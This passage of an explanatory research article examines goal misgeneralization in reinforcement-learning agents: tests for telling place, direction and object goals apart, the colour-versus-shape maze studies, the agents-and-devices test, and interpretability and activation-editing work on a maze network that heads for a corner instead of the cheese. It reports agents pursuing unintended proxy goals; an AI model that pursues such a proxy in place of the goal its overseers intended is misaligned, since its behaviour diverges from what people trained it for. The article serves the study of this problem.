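Such a cue can be quite unlike the goal an observer would name. Langosco and colleagues had also found an agent that seemed to prefer an object's colour to its shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference in a simpler environment and traced it to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent relied on to detect its target. Calling this a preference for "colour over shape" would therefore be misleading. Training did not determine which channel an agent would rely on, and roughly one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way.

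Language-model agents are also susceptible to objects that merely look like goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a grid world where it had to fetch a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, and the agent succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door, the key became useless but still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour.

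## Which tests tell place, direction and object goals apart?

Most of the results so far come from moving the object and watching where the agent goes. This separates agents that seek the object from agents that don't. But an agent that ignores the moved object could be heading for a place, following a direction or repeating a memorised route, and other tests are needed to find out which.

We can compare the tests using a hypothetical agent trained in mazes that it sees whole on the screen. It always starts at the bottom left, and the cheese is always in the top-right corner beside a red wall, which serves as a landmark like the end wall in CoinRun. Any of six tendencies would earn the reward. The agent might go up and right as far as the walls allow. It might head for a fixed part of the screen, the corner formed by the outer walls, the red wall, or the cheese. Or it might have no destination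 and repeat the moves it memorised for each maze.

The table shows where each of these agents would end up after a single change to a maze it knows from training, assuming it can still navigate.

| Change | Up and right | Patch of the picture | Corner of the maze | Red wall | Cheese | Memorised route | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the cheese | Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner | Cheese | Corner | Run in CoinRun and the maze |
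| Remove the cheese | Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner | Nowhere in particular | Corner | Run in CoinRun, with an invisible coin |
| Open the red wall, with the cheese gone | Through the wall and onwards | Stops at the corner | Stops at the corner | Stops at the wall | Nowhere in particular | Stops where the route ends | Run in CoinRun; proposal for the maze |
| Shift the maze up and right in the picture | Corner | The old patch, now inside the maze | Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner | Proposal |
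| Mirror the maze left to right | Top right | Top right | Top right | Top left | Top left | Gets stuck | Run on a language model; proposal for the maze |
| Change the start | Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner | Gets lost | Run on constructed paths; proposal for CoinRun |
| Swap the cheese for a gem | Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner | The gem, if it has the feature the agent learned to detect | Corner | Run in the maze, with objects in random places |

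Moving the cheese separates only the cheese-seeker from the other agents. Opening the wall, shifting the maze and mirroring it are together enough to separate all six. No other three tests would do, because only opening the wall separates the agent that seeks the corner of the maze from the one that follows a direction, only shifting the maze separates it from the one that seeks a patch of the picture, and only mirroring separates it from the one that seeks the red wall. Moving the cheese is still worth doing because the result is easy to interpret. Seeing an agent go straight to the moved cheese is more informative than seeing one wander when there is no cheese.

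For the mouse, the equivalent of CoinRun's permeable wall would be a passage leading on beyond the corner. Small mazes don't fill the picture, so a mouse that reaches the corner in mazes of every size isn't heading for one fixed patch in the middle of the picture. But shifting the maze wouldn't distinguish a mouse seeking the maze's top-right corner from one trying to get as near as possible to the top right of the picture, because both would end up in the same place. A maze with its top-right corner cut away might, if the square nearest the corner of the picture were no longer the one at the end of the top row.

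In CoinRun, moving the end of the level is a better way to tell place and direction goals apart than moving the agent's starting point. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that summarises a discussion at a summer school, proposes both changes. It suggests that "always travel to the right" and "go to the end of the level" could lead to different behaviour if the agent didn't start at the left edge, or if the level ended somewhere other than the right edge. However, an agent that starts in the middle of an ordinary level still has the end to its right, so both goals send it the same way.

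### Mirrors and rotations

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* recently tested several of these transformations, though on a language model that was told its goal. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids written out as text. The experimenters reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the shortest path length and the wall density. Across 300 random grids, no performance measure differed significantly between the original and transformed versions.

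The study concludes that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. Its results are good evidence against a bias that makes one arrangement consistently harder than another, but weaker evidence against a directional preference. If goals lie to the right of the start about as often as to the left, a preference for moving right helps in about as many grids as it hurts, so reflecting all the grids would leave the average unchanged. Comparing grids with the goal on the right to grids with the goal on the left would be a more sensitive test.

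Mirroring a maze is also different from mirroring only the agent's view of it. In a mirrored maze, pressing "right" still moves the mouse right on the screen. If the experimenter flips the picture but not the controls, pressing "right" moves the mouse left on the screen, so the left and right controls no longer work as the agent learned.

In one test, Shah and colleagues flipped their sphere-visiting agent's view and changed nothing else, and the agent got stuck. We can't infer its goal from this, because it could have got stuck whether it wanted to visit the spheres in the right order, follow its partner or reach a fixed place. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent only if it does some non-trivial task nearly as well as possible, and the agent with the flipped view did not. In their other test, the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could still see and steer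 normally, so where it went was evidence about its goal.

As a control for an altered maze, the experimenter could run the agent in a version with the same alteration but with all the candidate goals in one place. If the agent can't get there either, its failure when the goals are in different places isn't evidence of which one it was seeking.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why it is useful to check whether an agent's skills remain intact during a test. The robots in this study receive the direction to their goal as a separate input, so the experimenters could reverse it and leave everything else unchanged. In a U-shaped maze, this cut the success rate from 45.8% to 0.2% across three policies, 42 pairs of start and goal, and four initial headings. The robot may have driven competently the wrong way, or it may have lost the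 ability to drive properly. A second task, pushing a puck to a target, is easier to interpret. Reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still made frequent contact with the puck, which shows that it could reach the puck even though it could no longer push it to the right place. The maze mouse has no separate direction input to reverse, so the same test would require finding such a signal inside its network.

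### Taking position away as a cue

An experimenter can also make position useless from the start of training, rather than separating it from the object at test time. Langosco and colleagues did this in a second version of the maze, where the agent was rewarded for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. No location or direction predicted the reward, so the agent had to learn something about how the line looked. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, also randomly placed. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, leaving out runs where it had to cross the red line to get there.

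In some of the 102 runs, the agent may have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line, so the 89% could overstate its preference for colour over shape. The agent sees a picture 64 pixels across, while a human viewer sees one 512 pixels across. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that shrinking the picture made line-shaped objects vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time.

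Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this problem by drawing new objects in pure colours and using small mazes without dead ends, where the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, recording which object it chose and how long it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so they could tell an agent with an unusual preference from one that was just wandering.

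They also made the other object invisible to measure how often an agent stepped on it by accident. An agent heading for the yellow line still did so about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only one object will therefore reach it first in about 80% of runs, so they treated 80% as a full preference. The invisible coin in CoinRun likewise measures how often an agent reaches the coin by accident.

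Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape doesn't explain this, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

The proposed explanation is that yellow in a digital image is a mixture of full red and full green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at either colour channel alone. An agent that uses only the green channel sees a green line just as it saw the yellow line in training. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see the green line properly and goes for the yellow gem. With plain black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse, which fits this explanation. But this preference accounted for only about 56% of the variation in how agents chose between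 the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channels explain a good part of the behaviour but not all of it. The study describes the relationship as less robust than expected.

In a larger run, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another agent did worse than chance when both objects were lines in a single colour channel.

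I wouldn't read the study's figure of about 1 in 500 as the rate of any particular wrong goal, because the researchers searched many measurements for agents that stood out, and with enough measurements nearly every agent will be unusual in some way. The figure does show that a few training runs can't rule out a rare goal. If one agent in 500 learned a specific unwanted goal, ten runs would miss it about 98% of the time ($0.998^{10} \approx 0.98$).

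### What does a 60% success rate mean?

Suppose an agent seems to want both the cheese and the corner. It is tempting to turn its success rate into a measure of how much it wants each. Take an invented example in which a pure cheese-seeker reaches the cheese in 95% of test mazes, a pure corner-seeker runs into it by accident in 20%, and the agent under test gets it in 60%. If this agent seeks the cheese in a share $w$ of mazes and the corner in the rest, then

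$$0.95\,w + 0.20\,(1-w) = 0.60, \qquad w = \frac{0.40}{0.75} \approx 0.53.$$

The calculation assumes that the agent is a mixture, so it can't test whether that's true. An agent that picked a goal at random in each maze, and picked the cheese 53% of the time, would score 60%. An agent whose choice depended entirely on the layout would score the same if 53% of the test mazes had layouts that made it seek the cheese. An agent whose only goal was the cheese would also score 60% if it got lost in 40% of mazes.

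But the cheese-seeking part of the agent may be less skilled than the pure cheese-seeker. If its success rate is an unknown $q$, the equation becomes $qw + 0.20(1-w) = 0.60$, which has many solutions. The weight $w$ is 0.53 if $q$ is 0.95, 0.67 if $q$ is 0.80, and 1 if $q$ is 0.60, which would mean the agent has a single noisy goal. The weight also depends on the accidental rate. If that rate were 30% instead of 20%, the original calculation would give a weight of 0.46.

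We can learn more from where the agent goes when it misses the cheese. In the mixture, corner-seeking accounts for misses in about 37% of all mazes ($0.47 \times 0.80$), and failed attempts at the cheese for about 3%. So more than nine in ten misses should end at the corner, if the corner-seeking part always gets there. An agent that seeks only the cheese but navigates poorly should end up in many different places.

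Running the agent several times in the same maze would also help, because its choices will vary between runs if they are random but should mostly repeat if they depend on the layout. Mini and colleagues ran network 5 only once in each maze, so their data can't show how consistently the mouse chooses in any one maze. None of this rules out a single goal that puts some value on both the cheese and the corner.

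### Agents and devices

The agents-and-devices test, which Langosco and colleagues used to define goal misgeneralization, comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They give equal prior probability to the two explanations of a path $\tau$, an agent pursuing one of a list of goals and a device with no goal. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

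The agents can make mistakes. Each takes a best move towards its goal with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of $\epsilon$. In one example, an agent took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the test still classified the path as an agent's.

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of constructed path. The middle columns give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

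| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The right and wrong goals both score 0.9999 because both paths run straight to some square. The test shows whether some goal explains the path but doesn't identify the goal.

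The same framework can in principle identify the goal too, by comparing how well each candidate $R$ explains the path. A single path won't settle it. If the cheese is at (7,6) and the agent goes there, "reach (7,6)" and "reach the cheese" explain the path equally well. With paths from several mazes, we can multiply the probabilities,

$$P(R \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) \propto \eta(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\tau_i \mid R),$$

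where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of the goal. Once the cheese has moved a few times, one of the two products becomes far smaller than the other. This is the cheese-moving test again in the form of a calculation, and it can only compare goals that somebody has put on the list.

The list of goals in the gridworld test contains only squares to reach, which matters for CoinRun because "keep going right" isn't a square. In open space, a system that keeps going right is about the simplest possible device, since it presses right whatever is in front of it. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, a system that turns whenever it meets a wall. Their test firmly classifies it as a device, though they say one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. An agent with a directional proxy could therefore fail to meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralization unless the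 list of goals included directions.

Even the number of candidate goals can change whether a system is judged to be an agent. Suppose a system takes ten steps along a straight corridor and stops at a square that looks like any other. Under the formulas in "Agents and Devices", the path has probability $6/(11 \times 12 \times 13) \approx 0.0035$ if the system is a device. If it is an agent with $N$ equally likely goals, and only the goal of reaching the final square explains the path, the probability is $1/(11N)$. The system is then an agent with probability 0.87 if there are 4 possible goals, but only 0.06 if there are 400, because spreading the prior over more goals leaves less for the correct one. The choice of goals would matter less for a longer path with more turns.

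The test can also give the wrong answer when an agent changes goals. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A device explained the path better than an agent with a fixed goal (64.5 against 92.1, on the same scale as the table). When they allowed the agent to switch goals, its figure fell to 30.3, making it the better explanation. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching, so their version of the test might misclassify a mouse that first heads for the upper right and then turns aside for cheese.

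It is also unclear how well the method works outside toy settings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small gridworlds.

### How precisely can behaviour specify a goal?

Tests can show that an agent is heading for a place but leave the size of that place uncertain. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) considers an agent rewarded for reaching any square in a region up to four squares long. Even in the longest region, the best policy consistently aims for the nearer squares, so it would do just as well if only those squares carried the reward. As the region grew from one square to four, the proposed measure of goal-directedness fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when calculated with the known reward, but stayed between about 32 and 35 when the reward was treated as unknown. The agent was no less purposeful in the larger region,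 but the true reward was a less specific description of what it did.

The same ambiguity affects the mouse trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. If it goes to the corner in a new maze, its target could be the corner square or the whole region. Walling off the corner square would help tell these apart, because a mouse that wanted the region should go to another part of it. But a mouse that wanted to be as near the corner as possible might do much the same.

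*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking inside the system doesn't remove this problem, because a measurement of its internal state must also distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on a choice of reference frame, meaning the observer's prior commitments about how to describe the system rather than a set of coordinates. Neither argument makes the tests in the table pointless, because whether the mouse stops at an open wall doesn't depend on whether we call it an agent.

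Internal measurements can still help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. An agent that walks away from the cheese might have a different goal, or might have misjudged where the cheese is. In the language-model study, the researchers trained a separate classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, then examined moves that were wrong in the real grid. On average, 57.9% of these moves were right for the reconstructed grid, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid and not from a different goal.

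Some of that agreement must be chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is correct. The reconstructions were also imperfect. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves fitted them 82.5% of the time, compared with about 87% for the real grid. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer at the positions they had decoded from, the model's choices didn't change. So the study shows that the model's map can be decoded from those positions, but not that the model uses that particular copy to choose its moves.

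## How does the maze network encode where the cheese is?

Network 5, the maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, halfway through the network, that are active at the cheese's location. They identified no such channels for the corner.

The 64 by 64 picture of the maze passes through three blocks of five convolutional layers each. In each block, a pooling step after the first layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the grid's width and height. The other four layers form two pairs, each of which adds its output to its input. By the halfway point, after eight layers, the grid has shrunk to 16 by 16 and the number of channels has grown to 128. At that point, the network represents the maze with $128 \times 16 \times 16 = 32{,}768$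 numbers, called activations.

The early layers carry information about the cheese only in combinations of channels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected one of the maze networks by eye and found that the first layer's channels responded to walls, paths and corners. Several channels slightly later in the network responded near the mouse, but none singled out the cheese. The cheese did stand out when they grouped positions by their values across all the first layer's channels.

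### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked through all 128 channels at the network's halfway point while moving the cheese around the maze. In eleven of them, the positive activations visibly moved with the cheese. In channel 55, the clearest example, activations are typically around 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

This is a topographic code, in which the position of the active cell in the grid stands for a position on the map. The cells don't match the maze squares one to one, because the game grid is 25 squares wide and the channel only 16 cells wide. Mini and colleagues convert between them by simple scaling. If $x$ is a distance from the left edge in squares and $u$ is the same distance in cells, then

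$$u = \tfrac{16}{25}\,x.$$

If the cheese is in column 7, counting from 0, the middle of its column is at $x = 7.5$, so $u = 4.8$, which falls in cell 4. The middle of column 6 is at $u = 4.16$, also in cell 4. Each cell is about 1.56 squares wide, so neighbouring squares sometimes share one. The places where corridors can meet are at least two squares apart, so no two of them share a cell.

The 25 by 25 grid includes the padding around smaller mazes, so an active cell gives the cheese's position in the picture, not relative to the maze's walls. Cheese in the top-right square activates column 15 of the channel in the largest maze, but column 8 in a 3 by 3 maze in the middle of the picture. The mouse's choice between the cheese and the maze's corner depends on how far apart they are. These channels alone can't supply that distance, so the network must combine them with information about the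 walls.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

A channel's activations can track the cheese's position without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, Mini and colleagues used resampling: they ran the network on one maze, replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from a second maze, and ran the rest of the network as usual. If the channels affect behavior by encoding the cheese's position, the swap should change the mouse's behavior little when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and much more when it isn't.

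Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. So the channels influence the choice, mostly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

Several things might explain why the first figure is well below 100%. The new cheese position may be down the same branch as the old one, and the other 117 channels still come from the original maze. The mouse also ignores some cheese. When the swapped activations came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually headed for the top right, as it often does when real cheese is far from the top right.

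A second test gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured how much the swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square. They repeated the measurement with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

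As expected, the position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels. But most of the change occurred even when the cheese stayed in the same place, since 0.88% is about 70% of 1.26%.

Mini and colleagues tested whether the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position in the picture, and they concede that these figures are weaker than they would expect if that were entirely true. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse. That could explain why the cheese channels score higher than the random ones in the first column, but not why they don't score zero. If a channel depended only on the cheese's position, its activations would be identical in two mazes with the cheese in the same place, and swapping them would have no effect however influential the channel was. The channels must therefore carry other information that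 affects behaviour, perhaps about the walls or the mouse.

The averages are weaker evidence against the claim that the channels mainly convey the cheese's position, because at most squares in a maze the mouse doesn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner. A 25 by 25 maze has 337 open squares, of which 169 are always open and 168 connect them. If the swap completely reversed the mouse's decision at one square and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only $1/337$, or 0.3 percentage points. The gap between the two cheese conditions is 0.38 points. The average can therefore be small even if the effect at the fork is large, and Mini and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish many slight changes from a few important ones.

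The decision-square result better shows how the channels affect the choice of goal. It supports calling them cheese-tracking channels, though they may carry other information too. Other parts of the network may also carry information about the cheese, since the team's later edits to these channels steered the mouse less well than moving the real cheese did.

### A map inherited from the picture

The code is allocentric, because the active cells depend on where the cheese is in the picture and not on where the mouse is. The resampling procedure provides some evidence for this beyond how the channels look. Mini and colleagues describe storing one set of activations from the second maze and using it for every position of the mouse in the first. If the channels had encoded the displacement from mouse to cheese, the stored activations would have been wrong at nearly every square, and behaviour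 should have changed a great deal even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but it changed only slightly.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the network prefers to represent its goals on a map. The input is already a map, drawn in the same position at every step, and convolution preserves its layout. If $T_v$ shifts a picture by an amount $v$ and $F$ is a convolutional layer, then

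$$F(T_v\,x) = T_v\,F(x),$$

apart from effects at the edges. Shifting the cheese in the picture shifts its trace in every channel by the same amount. Pooling makes this only approximate, but it doesn't scramble the layout. Even an untrained network with random weights would have channels in which some trace of the cheese moved as the cheese moved. Training accounts for the fact that some channels single out the cheese from everything else, but the allocentric layout comes free with the picture and the architecture.

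The CoinRun agents had the same architecture, but their view follows the player, so a channel that responded to coins would encode the coin's position relative to the player rather than its position on the map. An agent that saw only its surroundings and still formed a map-based code would be much better evidence of a preference for such codes. Studies of other agents have looked at this kind of local view.

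### From a position to a move

Somewhere between the halfway point and the output, the network has to convert the cheese's position into a move up, down, left or right. The correct move depends on the walls as well as the positions of the mouse and the cheese, so subtracting one position from the other would not be enough. For example, the route to cheese on the mouse's right may begin by going left.

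The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* shows the result of this conversion in the direction channels of the last convolutional layer. Its author made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese started upward in one and rightward in the other. The activations of channel 121 differed sharply between them. The author then rotated both mazes through all four orientations and summed the channel's activations in each. The total was about 36 in the two cases where the path led up the screen, and between 1 and 11 in the other six.

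Other channels seemed to signal other moves. The ten with the largest differences included channels for right, left and down, and some for combinations such as "down or left". The author checked only two of them on random mazes, channel 121 for up and channel 73 for right. The table below covers, for each channel, 25 by 25 mazes in which the mouse was at the decision square and the channel's total was above 30.

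| Channel and cheese position | That move leads to the cheese | That move leads to the corner | Mouse makes that move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 121 (up), inside the trained region | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| 121 (up), outside it | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |
| 73 (right), inside the trained region | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 73 (right), outside it | 33% | 67% | 98% |

A high total is a reliable guide to the cheese only when the cheese is inside the trained region, but the mouse nearly always follows a high total whether or not the cheese is inside that region. Distance could explain part of the contrast, since the decision square tends to be closer to both targets when the cheese is inside the region, and the post didn't control for this.

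The author thinks the final layers use a high total as a sign that the path to the cheese is up, which is reliable in training but not elsewhere. But the channel matches the mouse's next move much better than it matches the direction of the cheese. The table also fits a second interpretation, in which the channel could simply represent the chosen move, and earlier layers have already made the choice between cheese and corner. If so, the channel passes on a mistake that arose somewhere else, and finding it doesn't tell us where the goal goes wrong.

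The channel does have a causal effect. The author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful to a mouse that starts at the bottom left. This raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of mazes, the mouse found the cheese only after the change, and in 3.5% it found the cheese only before. No single channel controls the direction, though. Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes changed the action probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

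The post sums each channel's activations because their layout seemed unimportant for its purpose. The only spatial pattern its author noticed was high values around the mouse. The cheese channels are active at the cheese's location and the direction channels at the mouse's, so to convert position into a move, the layers in between must carry information about the target to the mouse's location.

The network has just enough layers for a signal from the cheese to reach a mouse at the opposite side of the picture by the last convolutional layer. Halfway through the network, cheese in a corner of the picture can affect a patch of only about 5 by 5 cells. Each further convolution extends its reach by one cell, so three more extend it to 8 of the 16 cells across. Pooling then halves both numbers, to 4 of 8, and the last four convolutions extend the reach across the whole grid.

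It is less clear how the network finds the right corridor. Trim and Grayston saw hints of something like a flood fill in the second convolutional layer, with one pattern spreading from the mouse along the path to its right and another along the path above it. They describe these patterns as fuzzy and in need of further study. A literal flood fill that advanced one cell per layer would run out of layers long before it reached the end of a winding route, so it can't be the whole method in large mazes.

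The maze generator may make the task easier. Except where corridors can meet, each open square allows only vertical or only horizontal movement, depending on its row and column. The post's author wonders whether the network has separate circuits for the two kinds of square, and whether a clear "go up" channel would exist in less regular mazes.

After the last convolutional layer, two fully connected layers combine all the cells and channels into 15 outputs. Three of these mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down, and the other seven do nothing. The probability of moving right is the sum of the probabilities of the three outputs that mean right.

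### Where is the corner?

At least part of the network's preference for the corner must arise in the convolutional layers, because the direction channels come before the fully connected layers and already point towards the corner in many mazes. A fully connected layer could in principle also learn to favour routes towards the top right without any activations that represent the corner, because it has a separate weight for every cell of the grid.

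A convolutional layer applies the same detectors everywhere, so it can't treat a cell differently just because it is at the top right. A commenter on the original forum post asked why the cheese's distance from the corner should matter so much in such a network.

The network might recognize the corner by its appearance. Trim and Grayston found that the first layer encodes the maze's outer edges and corners differently from each other and from the inner walls. Later layers could use these codes to find the corner of a maze of any size, though they caution that the codes may be a by-product of convolution.

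Alternatively, the network may never represent the corner. Its detectors could be lopsided, so activity spreads along corridors more strongly from the upper right than from the lower left. The mouse would then tend to follow whichever corridor led furthest up and to the right. This would be a directional proxy that accounts for walls, whereas recognizing the corner would give a location proxy.

The available evidence doesn't distinguish between these. In one maze without cheese, Trim and Grayston let the mouse go either up or left, where left led towards the corner. It went left with 96% probability, which rules out a simple habit of going up but not a preference for corridors that eventually lead up and right. In another maze, with the cheese at the bottom left, they computed how much each part of the picture affected the network's output. The top-right region had a large effect and the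 cheese had very little. That region could matter because it contains the corner, or because the network needs its walls to plan a route.

Mini and colleagues also compared the activations of the layer with the cheese channels in a maze and in an edited copy where the path extended further into the top-right corner. Adding the difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, so this layer carries something relevant to the corner. But subtracting the difference did not make the mouse less likely to go there, and the difference is spread over all 128 channels, so it doesn't isolate a corner code comparable to channel 55.

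The direction-channel post offers what it calls a wild guess about why the network still points to the corner after learning to find cheese. The mouse may have first learned to go to the corner and then begun to learn about cheese, and training may have ended once it reached the cheese every time, before the older goal had disappeared. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that early goals can persist in this way in convolutional maze agents, although the goals it studied were objects of particular colours and shapes, not places.

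## Can the agent be redirected by editing its activations?

By changing a single activation in network 5 while it ran, Mini and colleagues could often steer the mouse to a chosen location without retraining the network or altering the maze. The edit works best for locations near the path to the top-right corner and fails for many others.

The edit changes one activation in channel 55, the clearest of the eleven cheese-tracking channels. At every step, the first half of the network runs as usual, one cell of the channel's 16 by 16 grid is set to +5.5, and the remaining layers compute a move. The edited cell is one of 32,768 activations at that layer and matches the target's position in the picture.

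Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6 in this channel, about one-ninth the size of the edit. Mini and colleagues chose the edit's size by trying different values in one maze. The edit leaves the activation from the real cheese in place, so the channel then has two active spots. When the team instead set every cell in the channel except the target to −0.2, the mouse behaved much as it did with the original edit, but the real cheese attracted it slightly less.

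Setting all of channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese, presumably because other channels carry the same information.

### Scoring a redirected mouse

To measure how strongly the mouse heads for a square, Mini and colleagues used the normalised path probability. If the shortest path from the start to that square takes $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$, the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

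$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

Suppose the target is three steps away and the correct moves have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The mouse reaches it without deviating with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$, and the score is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Taking the root stops long paths from scoring badly just because they are long. A 30-step path with the same mix of probabilities would also score 0.71, although the mouse would complete it without deviating in only about one of every 27,000 attempts.

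In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they set one cell to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. They removed the cheese for these tests so that it would not also influence where the agent went.

These scores can be much higher or lower than the mouse's success rate. For example, a mouse might make the correct move with probability 0.99 at every step of a 20-step path except one fork, where it turns correctly only 5% of the time. It would score 0.85 but nearly always end up somewhere else. Conversely, a mouse that often pauses on its way gets a low score even if it always arrives.

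Real cheese on the target square steered the mouse better than any of the edits, perhaps because other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits set one cell per channel to an artificially high value, which is a poor copy of the pattern that real cheese produces, so some of the shortfall could also come from this mismatch.

The mouse was harder to redirect to targets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. When seven channels were edited together, the score fell from about 0.9 for targets on that path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away. Part of this decline occurs because the mouse seldom visits those distant squares even without the edit. Mini and colleagues therefore also divided the score after the edit by the score before it. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even for targets the mouse was unlikely to reach.

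The effect of maze size shows why the comparison with the unedited mouse matters. Turner had the impression that the mouse was harder to redirect in small mazes, but in later measurements the average score fell as mazes got larger. Both could be right because small mazes have few forks, so the unedited mouse already has a good chance of reaching most squares. This makes the score high but leaves little for the edit to change.

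### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with edits to the whole layer. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square in both. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{maze, cheese, start}) - A(\text{maze, no cheese, start}).$$

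As the mouse moved through the maze, they added $\alpha$ times this vector to the layer's activations at every step. With $\alpha = -1$ and the mouse still at the start, this gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the layer's activations are different and subtracting the same vector no longer gives an exact match, so the edit is not guaranteed to work.

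Editing the activations with the cheese vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

Adding the vector, with $\alpha = +1$, had almost no effect. If the vector represented a general appetite for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular location. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would signal cheese that the network already detects. In support of this, subtracting the vector often made the mouse behave as it did when the cheese was removed from the picture. The behavior differed in a few mazes,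 so subtracting the vector is only approximately equivalent to hiding the cheese.

Grietzer's idea also predicts that a cheese vector from one maze will work in another if the cheese is in the same position, and it does. Judging by eye, the team found that the vector still works when the cheese is up to about two squares from its original position, but not much further. Two squares correspond to $2 \times 16/25 = 1.28$ cells of the channel grid. If the cheese's trace covers a few neighbouring cells, the old and new traces would still overlap after such a small shift.

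Because the vector has this limit but still works in a maze with different walls, its effect depends mainly on where the cheese is in the picture. It also keeps working as the mouse moves, although the team computed it with the mouse at the start. Like the resampling experiments, these results suggest an allocentric code for the cheese's position.

Besides network 5, Turner tried the technique on the networks trained with cheese in other regions, and it worked on all those that go out of their way for cheese. The results were less clean for network 14 and somewhat ambiguous for network 2, which rarely pursues cheese.

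### Adding a path to the corner

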